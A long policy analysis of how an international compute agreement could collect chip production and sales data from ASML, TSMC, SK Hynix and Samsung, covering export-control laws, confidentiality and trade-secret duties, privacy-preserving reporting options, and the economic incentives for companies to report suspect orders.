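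As of early December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved adding three export-control bills. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not released the final text of the defense bill, so it was still uncertain whether the MATCH Act would be included. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

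The Dutch objections might not apply to a compute agreement. The Netherlands could negotiate the terms of a treaty and decide whether to join, and Sjoerdsma has said he wants export control to be based on agreement among as many countries as possible. But he would probably object if American law required ASML to send its figures to Washington, even if a treaty body would want the same figures.

### Taiwan's permits and the new penalties

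Taiwan, where TSMC is based, controls exports through its Foreign Trade Act. A company needs a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and its application has to identify the buyer, the end user and the end use. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.

In October 2026 the Taiwanese government announced that it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled goods. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that once the change takes effect, smugglers will face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both. A single server with eight leading accelerators can cost several times the fine, so the prison term is a stronger deterrent.

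Taiwan's economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said some of the controls would correspond to American ones because of commitments in this year's trade deal with Washington. In that deal, the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in return for investment and other concessions. Taiwan therefore had a commercial reason to align its controls, and it might want a similar commercial benefit in return for reporting its chip production.

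The planned controls could give Taiwan information that TSMC doesn't have. A foundry often doesn't know where a chip goes after packaging, but Taiwanese companies build many of the world's AI servers. If they need a permit to export a server, Taiwanese officials will learn which company bought it and where it is supposed to go. A treaty body could then match some of TSMC's dies to data centers. The number would depend on whether exporters to trusted countries have to file a full application or can use a simpler procedure. The permit records would still leave out servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico or the United States, unless Taiwan also required a permit for the chips inside them.

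A permit for servers would not give Taiwan a count of TSMC's production either. Nobody applies for a permit when TSMC sends a die from its fab to its own packaging plant elsewhere in Taiwan, because the die stays in the country.

### South Korea as regulator and negotiator

South Korea also has a Foreign Trade Act, which requires permission to export "strategic items." The exporter files the contract and a statement from the end user, and must keep the paperwork for five years. The trade ministry can demand documents and inspect a company's offices and plants to enforce the rules. Even an unlisted item needs permission if the exporter has reason to think the buyer will use it for weapons.

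South Korea's export control list mostly follows what countries have agreed in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate their controls on dual-use goods. BIS added HBM to the American list without waiting for such an agreement. An American license requirement for HBM therefore doesn't automatically create a South Korean one, and the South Korean government may have no license file on a sale that the US government had to approve.

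The South Korean government has been most visible as a negotiator. In September 2021, during the worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers about their stocks, sales and main customers. Answering was voluntary, but American officials hinted that they could make it compulsory. South Korea's trade ministry raised the companies' concerns with the US government. Samsung and SK Hynix answered by the November deadline but left out the most sensitive details. TSMC also answered and said it had disclosed no data on specific customers.

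Seoul helped its companies give a narrower answer to the request, rather than refusing it or telling them to ignore it. It has played a similar role in the talks over American equipment for their Chinese plants, which led to open-ended permission in 2023 and then to the annual licenses. In a November 2025 trade deal, it also obtained an American promise that the terms of any future chip tariffs would be no worse for South Korea than for another country with at least as much chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan.

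A government with this record would probably join talks on HBM reporting early and ask what its companies would get in return. It might insist that Samsung and SK Hynix not have to report more than Micron does. That demand would be reasonable and would suit a treaty body, which needs figures from all three.

### Figures that need no license

All three governments already receive some trade and production data even when no license is required. Exporters file customs declarations that list the type, weight, value and destination of their goods. When SK Hynix ships memory to a packaging plant in Taiwan, South Korean customs officials see the shipment even if it needed no license. Unlike Bernstein's analysts, they can also look up the exporter's name.

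Governments also survey manufacturers for economic statistics. Taiwan and South Korea ask factories every month what they produced, shipped and kept in stock, and the EU collects production figures by product. The categories are much too broad to separate AI accelerators from other processors. Governments also promise companies that their figures will be used only for statistics, and statistics laws generally enforce that promise. A government that passed the answers to a treaty body would break it and might get worse answers to the next survey.

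A compute agreement would therefore need new legislation in each country. The Netherlands and South Korea could model theirs on the laws they use to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. These laws require chemical companies to declare certain production to the government, even if the chemicals never leave the country, and allow international inspectors to visit the plants.

Taiwan can't join that convention, but it has experience following rules it didn't help make. Its list of controlled goods is based on the EU's, and international nuclear inspectors visit its reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States.

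| Home government | What a new law would have to require | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML reports the location of each EUV and advanced DUV machine, including those inside the EU, and each sale, move or retirement it knows of | The EU holds much of the power over trade, so some of the law might have to come from Brussels |
| Taiwan | TSMC reports wafers, good dies and buyers for each advanced chip, including sales within Taiwan and production at its fabs abroad | Taiwan would be carrying out an agreement it could not sign |
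| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung report HBM made, delivered and in stock, by type and buyer, and Samsung also reports its foundry's advanced chips | Seoul may want the same duties for Micron, or trade concessions |

Production abroad would be awkward for all three governments. Taiwan can order TSMC to report on its fabs in Arizona, Japan and China, since the company's headquarters has the figures. But a host government might object, and so might a customer that chose a fab in Arizona partly to keep its orders away from Taiwan.

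### Whether companies follow their home governments

All of this assumes that a chipmaker obeys its home government. The record supports this assumption when the home government controls a license and the American government agrees with it. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never done so. This is only weak evidence that ASML obeys the Dutch government, because the American government wanted the same thing.

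The cases in which Washington moved first are more revealing, because the companies did what the American government wanted before their own governments required it. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei almost five years before Taiwan restricted sales to it. ASML canceled DUV shipments for which it still held Dutch licenses. In November 2026, TSMC and Samsung halted some Chinese orders without waiting for new laws at home.

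None of these home governments had forbidden the company to comply, so the cases don't show what would happen if one did. European companies faced that situation in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. The EU added the sanctions to its Blocking Statute, which made it illegal for the companies to obey them. Most big European companies still left Iran because they had more to lose in the United States. Total, the French oil company, gave up its large Iranian gas project.

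ASML would face a similar choice if the MATCH Act passed and the EU blocked it. The company makes important parts of its EUV machines in the United States, and the American government could cut off supplies and sales there. ASML would probably obey Washington or look for a way to satisfy both sides, perhaps by ending its Chinese contracts and citing commercial reasons.

The evidence suggests that chipmakers follow whichever government can do the most damage to their production, which so far has usually been the American one. While the United States belonged to a compute agreement, its wishes and the home governments' laws would agree. If it left, TSMC could face a Taiwanese duty to report and an American order to stop, and Taiwan's law might not be enough to keep the company reporting.

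### Governments that forward, keep or forbid

A home government that has collected a company's figures might forward them to Washington, keep them for its own use, or keep them and forbid the company to disclose them to anyone abroad.

Taiwan seems the most likely of the three to forward data to the US government. It is matching its controls to American ones under a trade deal, and TSMC reported the Sophgo case to both governments in the same month. Forwarding would be quick, and the US government already has officials who understand the figures, but China might not trust totals that came through it.

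The Dutch government appears to keep more to itself. Sjoerdsma told the US trade representative in November that cooperation with Washington on export control was world-class, but his ministry treats the content of its talks with allies as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much company data the governments exchange. South Korea has so far bargained over each request, so it might forward some figures and keep others.

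If each government chose differently, the companies' reports might be impossible to check. In the earlier example of 10,000 wafers, the foundry left 32,000 good dies out of its report. Suppose Taiwan forwarded that report to Washington while South Korea kept the delivery figures of SK Hynix and Samsung. The US government would have the false number of dies but could compare it only with Micron's deliveries. The South Korean government would know how many stacks its companies had delivered but not how many dies they were meant for. The missing dies would go unnoticed even though every company had reported to a government.

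South Korea could solve this without handing over its companies' order books. The treaty body could tell the South Korean government how much memory the reported dies should have needed, and the government could say whether deliveries were higher. The other members would have to trust the answer or have some right to check it.

All three governments have some means of forbidding their chipmakers to report their output to a treaty body, though none has done so, since no such body exists. South Korea and Taiwan have laws that protect national technology, and the EU could use its Blocking Statute, which covers foreign demands for information as well as foreign export bans. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the statute's list, ASML might have to refuse an American request for its service records in China. A treaty body that needed the same records would have to make its request under European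 law.

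## Duties of confidentiality to customers and states

A government may ask a chipmaker for sales figures that the company has already promised its customers to keep secret. The US Commerce Department's voluntary 2021 questionnaire is the best evidence of how such promises would affect reporting under a compute agreement.

### The questionnaire of September 2021

The chip shortage was stopping car production lines that year, and American officials suspected that some companies were hoarding. BIS's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) had 13 questions for companies that make or sell chips and 13 for companies that buy them. BIS invited foreign companies to answer too, and gave everyone until November 8. It asked producers for:

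- yearly sales of their chips since 2019, by expected use;
- the products with the largest backlog, with last month's sales, the place of manufacture, and each product's top three customers and their shares;
- days of inventory, whether finished, in progress or incoming;
- spare capacity and any plans to expand.

A full answer would have given BIS much of what a treaty body might want to know about a product. If a foundry reported selling 100,000 units of a chip in a month, with 60 percent going to one customer, BIS could calculate that the customer had bought 60,000.

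On the day BIS published the request, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). She repeated the threat on the day of the deadline. She told Bloomberg that by then she had called the heads of all the major chip producers and that each had promised to comply.

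The companies had commercial reasons to resist. Kim (2021) reported in *Korea backs Samsung, SK over US moves for defense law* that people at Samsung feared sharing data linked to clients such as Apple and Tesla, which buy different chips at different prices, would weaken the company in price negotiations. They also suspected that the figures might help Intel. Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, quoted a source who thought memory makers had more to lose than foundries, because one memory design goes into many devices. A buyer who learns that SK Hynix has a full warehouse can press for a discount or go to Samsung, but a buyer whose chip TSMC makes to order can't switch so easily.

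In late October TSMC said that it would "never provide our confidential client information." The US Commerce Department then dropped its demand for customer names. It let companies group their sales into categories such as "automotive," "PC" and "mobile," according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021).

TSMC answered before the deadline and said it had included nothing specific to any customer. Samsung asked BIS to keep its whole submission confidential and still left out customer information, which it said its contracts barred it from disclosing. SK Hynix made part of its answer public, omitted details about particular clients, and said it had provided what it could while keeping its clients' trust.

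It is harder to tell what else was missing, because companies could file a public version and a confidential one. China Daily (2021) wrote that TSMC had reportedly left most of the form blank. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging and test company, left most columns of its form blank but attached a data sheet that the public could not open. TSMC may have done something similar.

The U.S. Department of Commerce seemed fairly satisfied with the answers it received. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major producer. The department learned that buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021, and it traced the worst shortages to particular older processes. It didn't need customers' names for this. The same answers would have been much less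 useful to a treaty body, which has to know who owns the chips.

### What the refusals predict

Samsung's explanation made legal sense. Confidentiality agreements usually allow a company to disclose what the law requires, but that exception doesn't cover answers to a voluntary questionnaire. If Commerce had ordered Samsung to answer, its explanation would mostly not have applied. The 2021 refusals are therefore weak evidence of what TSMC and Samsung would do if the law required them to disclose information.

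Samsung expected the government to keep its submission confidential, but it still withheld its customers' names. A treaty body that relied on voluntary disclosure would probably get the same response, even if its security were excellent.

A year later, in October 2022, BIS sent a mandatory survey to about 200 organizations under the Defense Production Act, and 194 responded, according to its *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023). Under BIS's regulations for such surveys, a private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering. An answer is also noncompliant if it gives only aggregate information where BIS asked for specifics, so the broad categories of 2021 would not have complied if the survey had asked for names.

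A company that refuses can face a subpoena and then a court order. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine alone would have done little to deter TSMC, whose revenue in 2022 averaged about $10,000 every four seconds.

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) survey did not test whether TSMC would name its buyers. Its form, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, had sections on suppliers of materials and equipment but none on customers. It asked only for each plant's weekly capacity in wafers and the share of sales going to each kind of use. BIS's authority was also limited to organizations that operate in the United States, and some foreign chip companies answered only for their American sales offices. The responses covered $32 billion of about $139 billion in worldwide foundry revenue. Since TSMC alone earned $75.9 billion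 that year, most of its sales must have been missing.

The quarterly reports under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule are a closer match because they list the customer, product and quantity. Nothing public suggests that TSMC or Samsung has refused to file them. But BIS avoided most of the conflict with customers by making their consent a condition of authorized status.

A compute agreement could forbid foundries from making AI chips for any designer that does not consent to the disclosure of its confidential information. Nvidia might object, but it couldn't avoid the requirement by switching foundries if TSMC, Samsung and Intel all had to impose it.

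The frequency of data requests may cause more trouble than it did in 2021, because a treaty body would want new figures every quarter. Kwon reports in *Moon Seung-wook, Minister of Industry, Urges US Commerce Secretary* that Moon, South Korea's industry minister, told US Commerce Secretary Raimondo that handing over supply-chain data should happen only once.

### What a customer contract allows

Suppose TSMC has to report that in one quarter it delivered 480,000 good dies for accelerator X to designer Y. Y would not want its competitors to see this figure, because they could use it to estimate how many accelerators Y was about to sell and perhaps guess when.

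Foundries rarely publish their contracts, but confidentiality clauses typically require the foundry to keep the customer's information secret and use it only for the customer's order. The usual exceptions cover information that is already public, that the foundry already knew, or that it developed independently. Another exception allows disclosure that a law or court requires, but the foundry must often warn the customer first, where the law permits, and disclose no more than necessary.

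A Taiwanese statute requiring the report would fit this last exception. An American order probably would too, if it legally binds TSMC, as the current rules do for chips made with American tools. But some contracts refer only to "applicable law," and a customer could dispute whether that includes a foreign order. A treaty alone would not normally help, because TSMC would still be disclosing the figures by choice.

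The duty to warn the customer is harmless for routine reports, since every designer would know about them, but it would be a serious problem in an investigation. If a treaty body asked TSMC about a customer like Sophgo and TSMC had to tell Sophgo first, the people behind the order could move the chips or destroy records. The statute would need to let inspectors forbid the warning.

Limits on use can cause more trouble than limits on disclosure. BIS noted, for example, that a foundry may be barred from analyzing a design file. An exception for disclosures required by law doesn't clearly solve this, because TSMC can't disclose a performance figure it has never calculated. A reporting law would have to require the foundry to examine the file, or require the designer to supply the figure and let an inspector check it. TSMC already has the name, the product and the quantity in its order and shipping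 records, so it can report those without examining the file.

ASML and SK Hynix also have customers to protect. ASML's service engineers work inside other companies' fabs, so a report on how heavily a machine is running would reveal something about its owner's production. The machine's location is less sensitive, though it could still reveal an unannounced expansion.

### Trade secrets and protected technology

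TSMC would still have to consider trade secret law even if designer Y consented. South Korea, Taiwan and the EU define a trade secret similarly, as information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Customers' names and order sizes can qualify. These laws mostly punish people who take or disclose such information without permission, so TSMC could usually disclose it with consent or under a legal duty to report.

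The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets leaves in place EU and national rules that require companies to disclose information to public authorities in the public interest. A Dutch law could therefore make ASML report the locations of its machines even if they were trade secrets, but the directive does not give the same standing to a US government order.

South Korea and Taiwan also have laws protecting national technology, with much heavier penalties. The *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sets out the South Korean rules as of 2023. The government designates technology as "national core technology" if its disclosure abroad could seriously harm security or the economy. A company that developed such technology with government research subsidies needs the industry minister's approval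 to transfer it to a foreign company. If the company did not use subsidies, it must notify the minister in advance, and the minister can stop the transfer if it is likely to harm national security.

The list of core technologies includes methods for designing, making and stacking advanced DRAM, which are central to HBM. But the law concerns methods and technical information. A statement such as "SK Hynix delivered 1.92 million stacks for accelerator X" probably falls outside it, because a competitor couldn't learn from it how to make a stack.

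The customer, product and quantity are commercial facts, but adding the number of wafers brings a report closer to revealing protected technology. Anyone who knew both the dies printed and the good dies in the earlier example could work out the foundry's yield. Yield depends on the foundry's production methods, and competitors would like to know it. It is also sensitive for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where a difference of a few percentage points can determine which company makes money.

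Employees would want to know the legal limits on disclosure before sharing any information. Data Center Dynamics' *South Korea trebles maximum prison sentence for tech IP theft* reports that smuggling designated technology out of South Korea can bring up to 18 years in prison. South Korea tightened the law again in December 2024. According to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, the government can now require a company to have officials determine whether it holds core technology. SK Hynix's lawyers would probably ask the ministry to approve a reporting form before anyone filled it in.

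Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has provided for prison terms of 5 to 12 years for passing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" to foreign or Chinese interests. The government's list of these technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometers and below. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers under the act over secrets of the company's 2-nanometer process. An official sales report has little in common with the secrets in that case, but a treaty body that asked for yields or process settings would be requesting the kind of information the act protects.

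In 2021, Moon told parliament that the South Korean companies were working out what they could submit to the US government without breaking confidentiality clauses or domestic law, as Kwon reported in *Semiconductor Companies Submit Minimal Data to US Government*.

### What the receiving government may pass on

Once TSMC sends its report to a government, that government has its own duty to keep the report confidential. This duty reassures companies, but it could also stop the government from sharing the figures with a treaty body.

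Under the *Enforcement* section of the U.S. Code's export-control law, information from licenses and required reports stays secret unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The same protection covers information the government obtains or provides in connection with a treaty. In an older case, described in a court ruling on Justia, the Commerce Department refused to release even the names of license holders because the names could help competitors.

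Commerce may share the confidential information with other federal agencies, and must give it to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chairman or ranking minority member asks. The committee may not publish it unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Companies may still worry about leaks. The rough value of Sophgo's orders from TSMC became public in a committee chairman's letter, though the figure may have come from somewhere other than BIS's files.

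The section does not mention foreign governments or treaty bodies among those who may receive the information. Arguably, the law forbids only public disclosure and so allows a confidential transfer. The Department of Justice read an earlier version of the law that way in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, but it was considering transfers to American agencies. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, so few officials would risk prosecution by extending that reading to foreign transfers.

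Other American rules are clearer. The Code of Federal Regulations bars giving export filings to foreign governments for any purpose. Answers to surveys under the Defense Production Act are also confidential, and BIS publishes only totals. An official who willfully and illegally discloses an answer faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to give one.

Congress has already written the kind of exception a compute agreement would need. The law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies' information, but the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* makes an exception for the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the convention's treaty body. The U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure* (2025), enacted in December, lets officials share certain national security information with the governments of allies and partners, and publish anonymized data.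 The chemical weapons law is a better model for negotiators because China is neither an American ally nor a partner.

South Korea would need an exception too, at least for technical details. Its agencies may not disclose information on national core technology unless disclosure is unlikely to harm security or the economy. Before disclosing it, they must collect the opinions of interested parties, get the industry minister's consent and, within 20 days of an application, send the case to a committee. This process could be tolerable for a single request but would be a nuisance for a quarterly report, so a new statute should approve the reporting form once for all reports.

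The table shows how these duties apply to TSMC's report on designer Y, or to the equivalent report from SK Hynix or ASML. The second column assumes a statute in the country whose law creates the duty or, if a contract creates the duty, in the company's home country.

| Duty | Does it give way to a domestic statute? | To a foreign order? | To a treaty with no statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the customer | Yes, though the company may have to warn the customer | Usually, if the order binds the company | Usually not |
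| South Korean technology law | Yes, if the statute exempts the report | No, but a plain sales figure probably falls outside the law | Possibly, because ratified treaties have the force of statutes |
| Taiwanese technology law | Yes, if the statute exempts the report | No, but a plain sales figure probably falls outside the law | No, since Taiwan would not be a party |
| EU trade-secret law | Yes | Not by itself | Possibly in the Netherlands, where some treaty terms apply directly |
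| US duty to protect company reports | Yes, as with chemical weapons | No | Unclear, so officials would want a statute |

A domestic statute resolves almost every conflict with confidentiality duties, which is another reason for each home government to collect its own companies' figures. Chinese limits on sending data abroad would still apply to some of the same customers, and a Taiwanese or Dutch statute can't remove those limits.

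### Ways to reveal less

The Commerce Department got its 150 responses partly by accepting less detail. A treaty body could also accept less detail, but each detail it gave up would make some kind of cheating easier.

Totals are the most familiar compromise, but they protect customers poorly when one customer dominates. Suppose TSMC reports only that it delivered 1,000,000 AI dies in a quarter. The largest customer bought 700,000, the second-largest 200,000 and the rest 100,000. The second-largest customer can subtract its own order and conclude that its rival bought at most 800,000, which is only 14 percent too high. Statistics offices often withhold a total when

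T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Here T is the total, x₁ and x₂ are the two largest customers' shares of it, and p is the margin of error, in percent, that the office wants to preserve. The left side is 100,000. If p is 15, the right side is 105,000, so publishing even this total would reveal too much.

Totals would also make the comparison between dies and memory unreliable, because an accelerator like Nvidia's B200 needs four HBM stacks per die, while the H200 needs six. Shifting 64,000 dies from the first type to the second would raise the expected memory by 128,000 stacks. A gap of that size exposed the false yield in the earlier example, so a cheating foundry could explain it as a change in product mix.

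Delaying reports protects customers better, because last year's orders are much less useful to a competitor than next quarter's. The delay hardly weakens monitoring if it applies only to the public. If it also applies to the treaty body, a cheater has more time to hide chips. The foundry in the earlier example hid enough dies for 16,000 accelerators in one quarter. With a year's delay, it could do the same for four more quarters before anyone checked the first report, bringing the total to 80,000 accelerators.

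Coded names, like the "Customer A" of TSMC's annual report, would let a treaty body track chip orders without knowing who placed them. TSMC and SK Hynix would have to use the same code for the same designer so that the body could compare their orders, which means somebody would have to assign the codes and keep the list of names behind them. A public formula that turned names into codes would not hide the designers' identities, because there are so few designers that anyone could run all their names through it and see which codes matched.

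Even good code names may not hide the biggest buyers, since few companies could order 480,000 large dies in a quarter. They would much better hide small, unfamiliar buyers, the customers a treaty body most needs to investigate. For example, if Sophgo had appeared only as "Designer 41," the treaty body could not have investigated its owners.

An independent custodian could keep more of the useful detail. Chipmakers already share some data through an industry body, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which collects its members' sales figures and publishes totals by product and region. A custodian for a compute agreement would receive the full reports and match dies to memory for each product. It would tell the treaty body only when the figures disagreed, and would otherwise keep Designer Y's name to itself.

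A custodian holding the whole industry's order books would be an obvious target for spies. The government of the country where it kept its files might also demand to see them. The United States and China would both have to trust its staff or be able to check their work.

They would also have to agree on when the custodian must reveal a name. If it did so for every small mismatch, companies would gain little privacy. If it waited until memory deliveries were more than 5 percent above what the reported dies required, a foundry and customer that knew the threshold could hide some accelerators without a name being revealed. On the earlier order, which had a reported need for 1,792,000 stacks, they could hide 11,200 accelerators a quarter.

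## The commercial case for and against reporting

A foundry that helped a customer hide accelerators would risk a fine and the loss of its licenses to keep the customer's business, while a foundry that reported the customer would certainly lose that business. Legal scholars have long studied this dilemma, mostly among accountants and lawyers whose clients turn out to be committing fraud.

### When a supplier can stop a customer's wrongdoing

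Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For instance, a client will struggle to sell its shares if its accountant refuses to approve false accounts. The law therefore punishes an accountant who approves them, as well as the client for the fraud.

Kraakman expected such penalties to work under four conditions:

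- The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers themselves don't deter it.
- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties may not deter buyers from diverting chips. Huawei was already on the US Entity List when it needed dies for its processors, and a front company can close before anyone collects a fine from it. Foundries also have little direct financial reason to stop diversion, because they earn as much from a diverted order as from a legitimate one.

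The third condition depends on the product. Only ASML can supply EUV machines, so a buyer it refuses cannot get one elsewhere. For DUV machines, ASML names Canon and Nikon as its main competitors, and it also faces newer competitors that want their countries to be self-sufficient. A designer that TSMC turns away can go to SMIC, though it will probably get a slower chip and a lower yield. A memory buyer that SK Hynix turns away can try Samsung or Micron, which sell much the same products.

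Detection is cheap when a forbidden company's name is already in the supplier's files, but exposing a front company takes much more investigation.

Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who refuse to take part in wrongdoing, from whistleblowers, who disclose it. A compute agreement would need chipmakers to do both. If TSMC declined a suspicious order without reporting it, it would have done its job as a gatekeeper, but the treaty body would learn nothing and the designer could try another foundry. Routine reports are easier for a company to accept because it can report how many chips a customer orders and still sell them. When it reports a suspicious order, it usually has to give up the sale too.

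Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers will want to be gatekeepers and whether their clients will let them. A client who can easily find another lawyer has little reason to put up with a strict one. The same should be true of chip customers, though they have fewer suppliers to choose from.

A supplier's concern for its reputation may not be enough to ensure honest reporting either. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law paper on companies that certify other companies' products, notes that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly faced accusations of laxity and collusion. Credit-rating agencies misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis, while the companies selling those investments were paying for the ratings. A foundry would likewise be reporting on customers who pay it.

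### A rule for a suspect order

Suppose a company suspects that an order will end up with a forbidden buyer. If it cares only about money, it will report the order when

q(F + L) + B > C + R

The terms are:

- q, the chance that someone discovers its silence;
- F, the fine if that happens;
- L, the loss of licenses or supplies that would come with the fine;
- B, any reward for reporting;
- C, the sales and customer trust that it loses by reporting;
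- R, the retaliation it expects, mainly from China.

A chipmaker that reports a $500 million order with a 50 percent profit margin loses $250 million of profit. That margin is plausible for TSMC, whose net income was 56 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The largest fine is twice the value of the sales, or $1 billion. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* gave the same figure for a possible Sophgo settlement. If L, B and R are all zero and C is only the lost profit, reporting pays when q × $1 billion is more than $250 million, which requires a chance of discovery above 25 percent.

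The size of the order makes no difference to this result. If m is the profit margin and f is the fine as a multiple of the sales, the company needs

q > m / f

A fine of twice the sales is therefore a much weaker deterrent to silence in advanced chips than in a business with a 10 percent margin, where q has to be only 5 percent.

Companies rarely pay the maximum fine, and they never pay it immediately. The next table assumes the company can earn a 10 percent annual return on the money until it has to pay.

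| Penalty if silence is discovered | Worth today | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine, paid at once | $1,000 million | 25% |
| Full fine, paid after three years | $751 million | 33% |
| Half the fine, paid at once | $500 million | 50% |
| Half the fine, paid after three years | $376 million | 67% |
| Seagate's rate (27% of sales), paid at once | $135 million | Even certain discovery is not enough |

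A three-year delay is realistic, since Seagate's penalty came 31 months after the company announced its sales to Huawei. Negotiation matters more than delay, because halving the fine doubles the chance of discovery the government needs to achieve, while a three-year delay raises it by a third. The manager who wins the order may also have changed jobs by the time the fine arrives, so the people deciding could give the fine even less weight than it has in the formula.

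### After the chips have shipped

The calculation changes if the company discovers the problem only after delivery, because it already has its profit. Reporting will then bring a certain fine, but a smaller one than being caught would. GlobalFoundries paid 3 percent of the value of its shipments after reporting them. If a company expected to pay 3 percent for reporting and 200 percent for being caught, it should report whenever the chance of discovery was above 1.5 percent. If it expected to pay 53 percent for reporting, the share that Exyte paid, the chance would have to be above 26.5 percent.

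With rates this far apart, a cautious lawyer would plan for the higher one. A treaty body or home government could make reporting much more attractive by publishing a fixed, low rate for companies that report early. The government would collect less in fines, but it might get the reports in time to find the chips.

Rewards could also help before delivery. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine on the $500 million order is $100 million, so the government would have to offer more than $150 million to make up for the lost profit. Few governments would want to pay TSMC that much for obeying the law. A foundry might even accept doubtful orders just to report them. Quicker license approvals would be cheaper and harder to abuse.

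### The threat of losing tools or licenses

For TSMC, L could be far larger than any fine. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or about $440 million a day. If Washington responded to a concealed order by cutting off American parts and service, and TSMC lost a month of production as a result, the loss at a 50 percent margin would be about $6.7 billion. With the full fine added, staying silent would lose money on average even if the chance of discovery were only 3.3 percent.

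But stopping TSMC for a month would also stop most of the world's supply of AI accelerators, including Nvidia's. TSMC's managers might reasonably doubt that an American president would do it. If they thought there was a 5 percent chance of this punishment after discovery, L would be only $335 million, and the chance of discovery would have to be about 19 percent. A smaller company that nobody depends on should take the threat more seriously.

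The most practical way to change the decision may be to raise q, the chance of detection. An accelerator can remain in use for years, and someone could find it in any quarter. A 7 percent chance each quarter would compound to 25 percent over one year and 44 percent over two. Ownership checks, teardowns and comparisons with memory deliveries would all raise the quarterly chance.

### What each company has at stake

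The companies' own figures give a rough idea of how large C and L could be.

| | ASML | TSMC | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent quarterly sales | €11.7 billion (July to September 2026) | $40.2 billion (April to June 2026) | About $7.6 billion from HBM alone (July to September 2026, Bernstein's estimate) |
| Exposure to China | About 20% of sales in 2026 | Roughly a tenth of revenue in 2025, and a foundry in Nanjing | Large memory plants that need yearly US licenses |
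| Dependence on the United States | Makes important parts of its EUV machines there | American tools; North American customers bring in about three-quarters of revenue | American tools; American chip designers buy much of its HBM |
| An order of 500 million, in the currency shown | About four days' sales | About one day's sales | About six days' HBM sales |

ASML has the most to lose in China. In January, it expected sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year (ASML, 2026). By October, its forecast had risen to €44 billion to €45 billion, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). Throughout the year, the company expected about 20 percent of sales to come from China, so its expected Chinese sales grew from roughly €7 billion to almost €9 billion.

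Most of ASML's revenue in China comes from new machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts its service revenue there at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, out of total Chinese sales of up to $9 billion. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

In the worst case, reporting one customer would cost ASML every Chinese customer, and silence would cost it every customer elsewhere for the same length of time. If s is China's share of sales and margins are the same everywhere, ASML should report when the chance of the second outcome is greater than

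s / (1 − s)

At a 20 percent share, that is 25 percent. It was 50 percent for ASML in 2025, when a third of its revenue came from China, and it is about 11 percent for TSMC. Neither outcome is likely to be so complete, but the comparison shows why a company that sells less to China should be easier to persuade.

SK Hynix's incentives are harder to judge. Beijing could threaten its plants in China, but those plants also depend on American licenses that Washington has to renew every year. SK Hynix has closer competitors than ASML or TSMC has, and losing one big accelerator customer would badly hurt its HBM business. Nvidia therefore probably has more influence over SK Hynix's willingness to report than any Chinese buyer does.

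None of the three companies seems to publish what it spends on export compliance. ASML's *Financial performance* gives €1.26 billion for selling, general and administrative costs in 2025, but that also covers sales staff, managers and much else. Bosch's 66 additional compliance employees are a better guide. If each cost €200,000 a year, the total would be about €13 million, or 0.04 percent of ASML's sales. For companies this large, preparing reports costs very little compared with the sales the reports might put at risk.

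### Full order books

In an AI boom, a chipmaker can replace a lost customer quickly. If TSMC turned down the $500 million order and sold enough of the wafers to a waiting customer to recover 90 percent of the profit, it would lose $25 million instead of $250 million. The full fine would then deter TSMC from staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above 2.5 percent.

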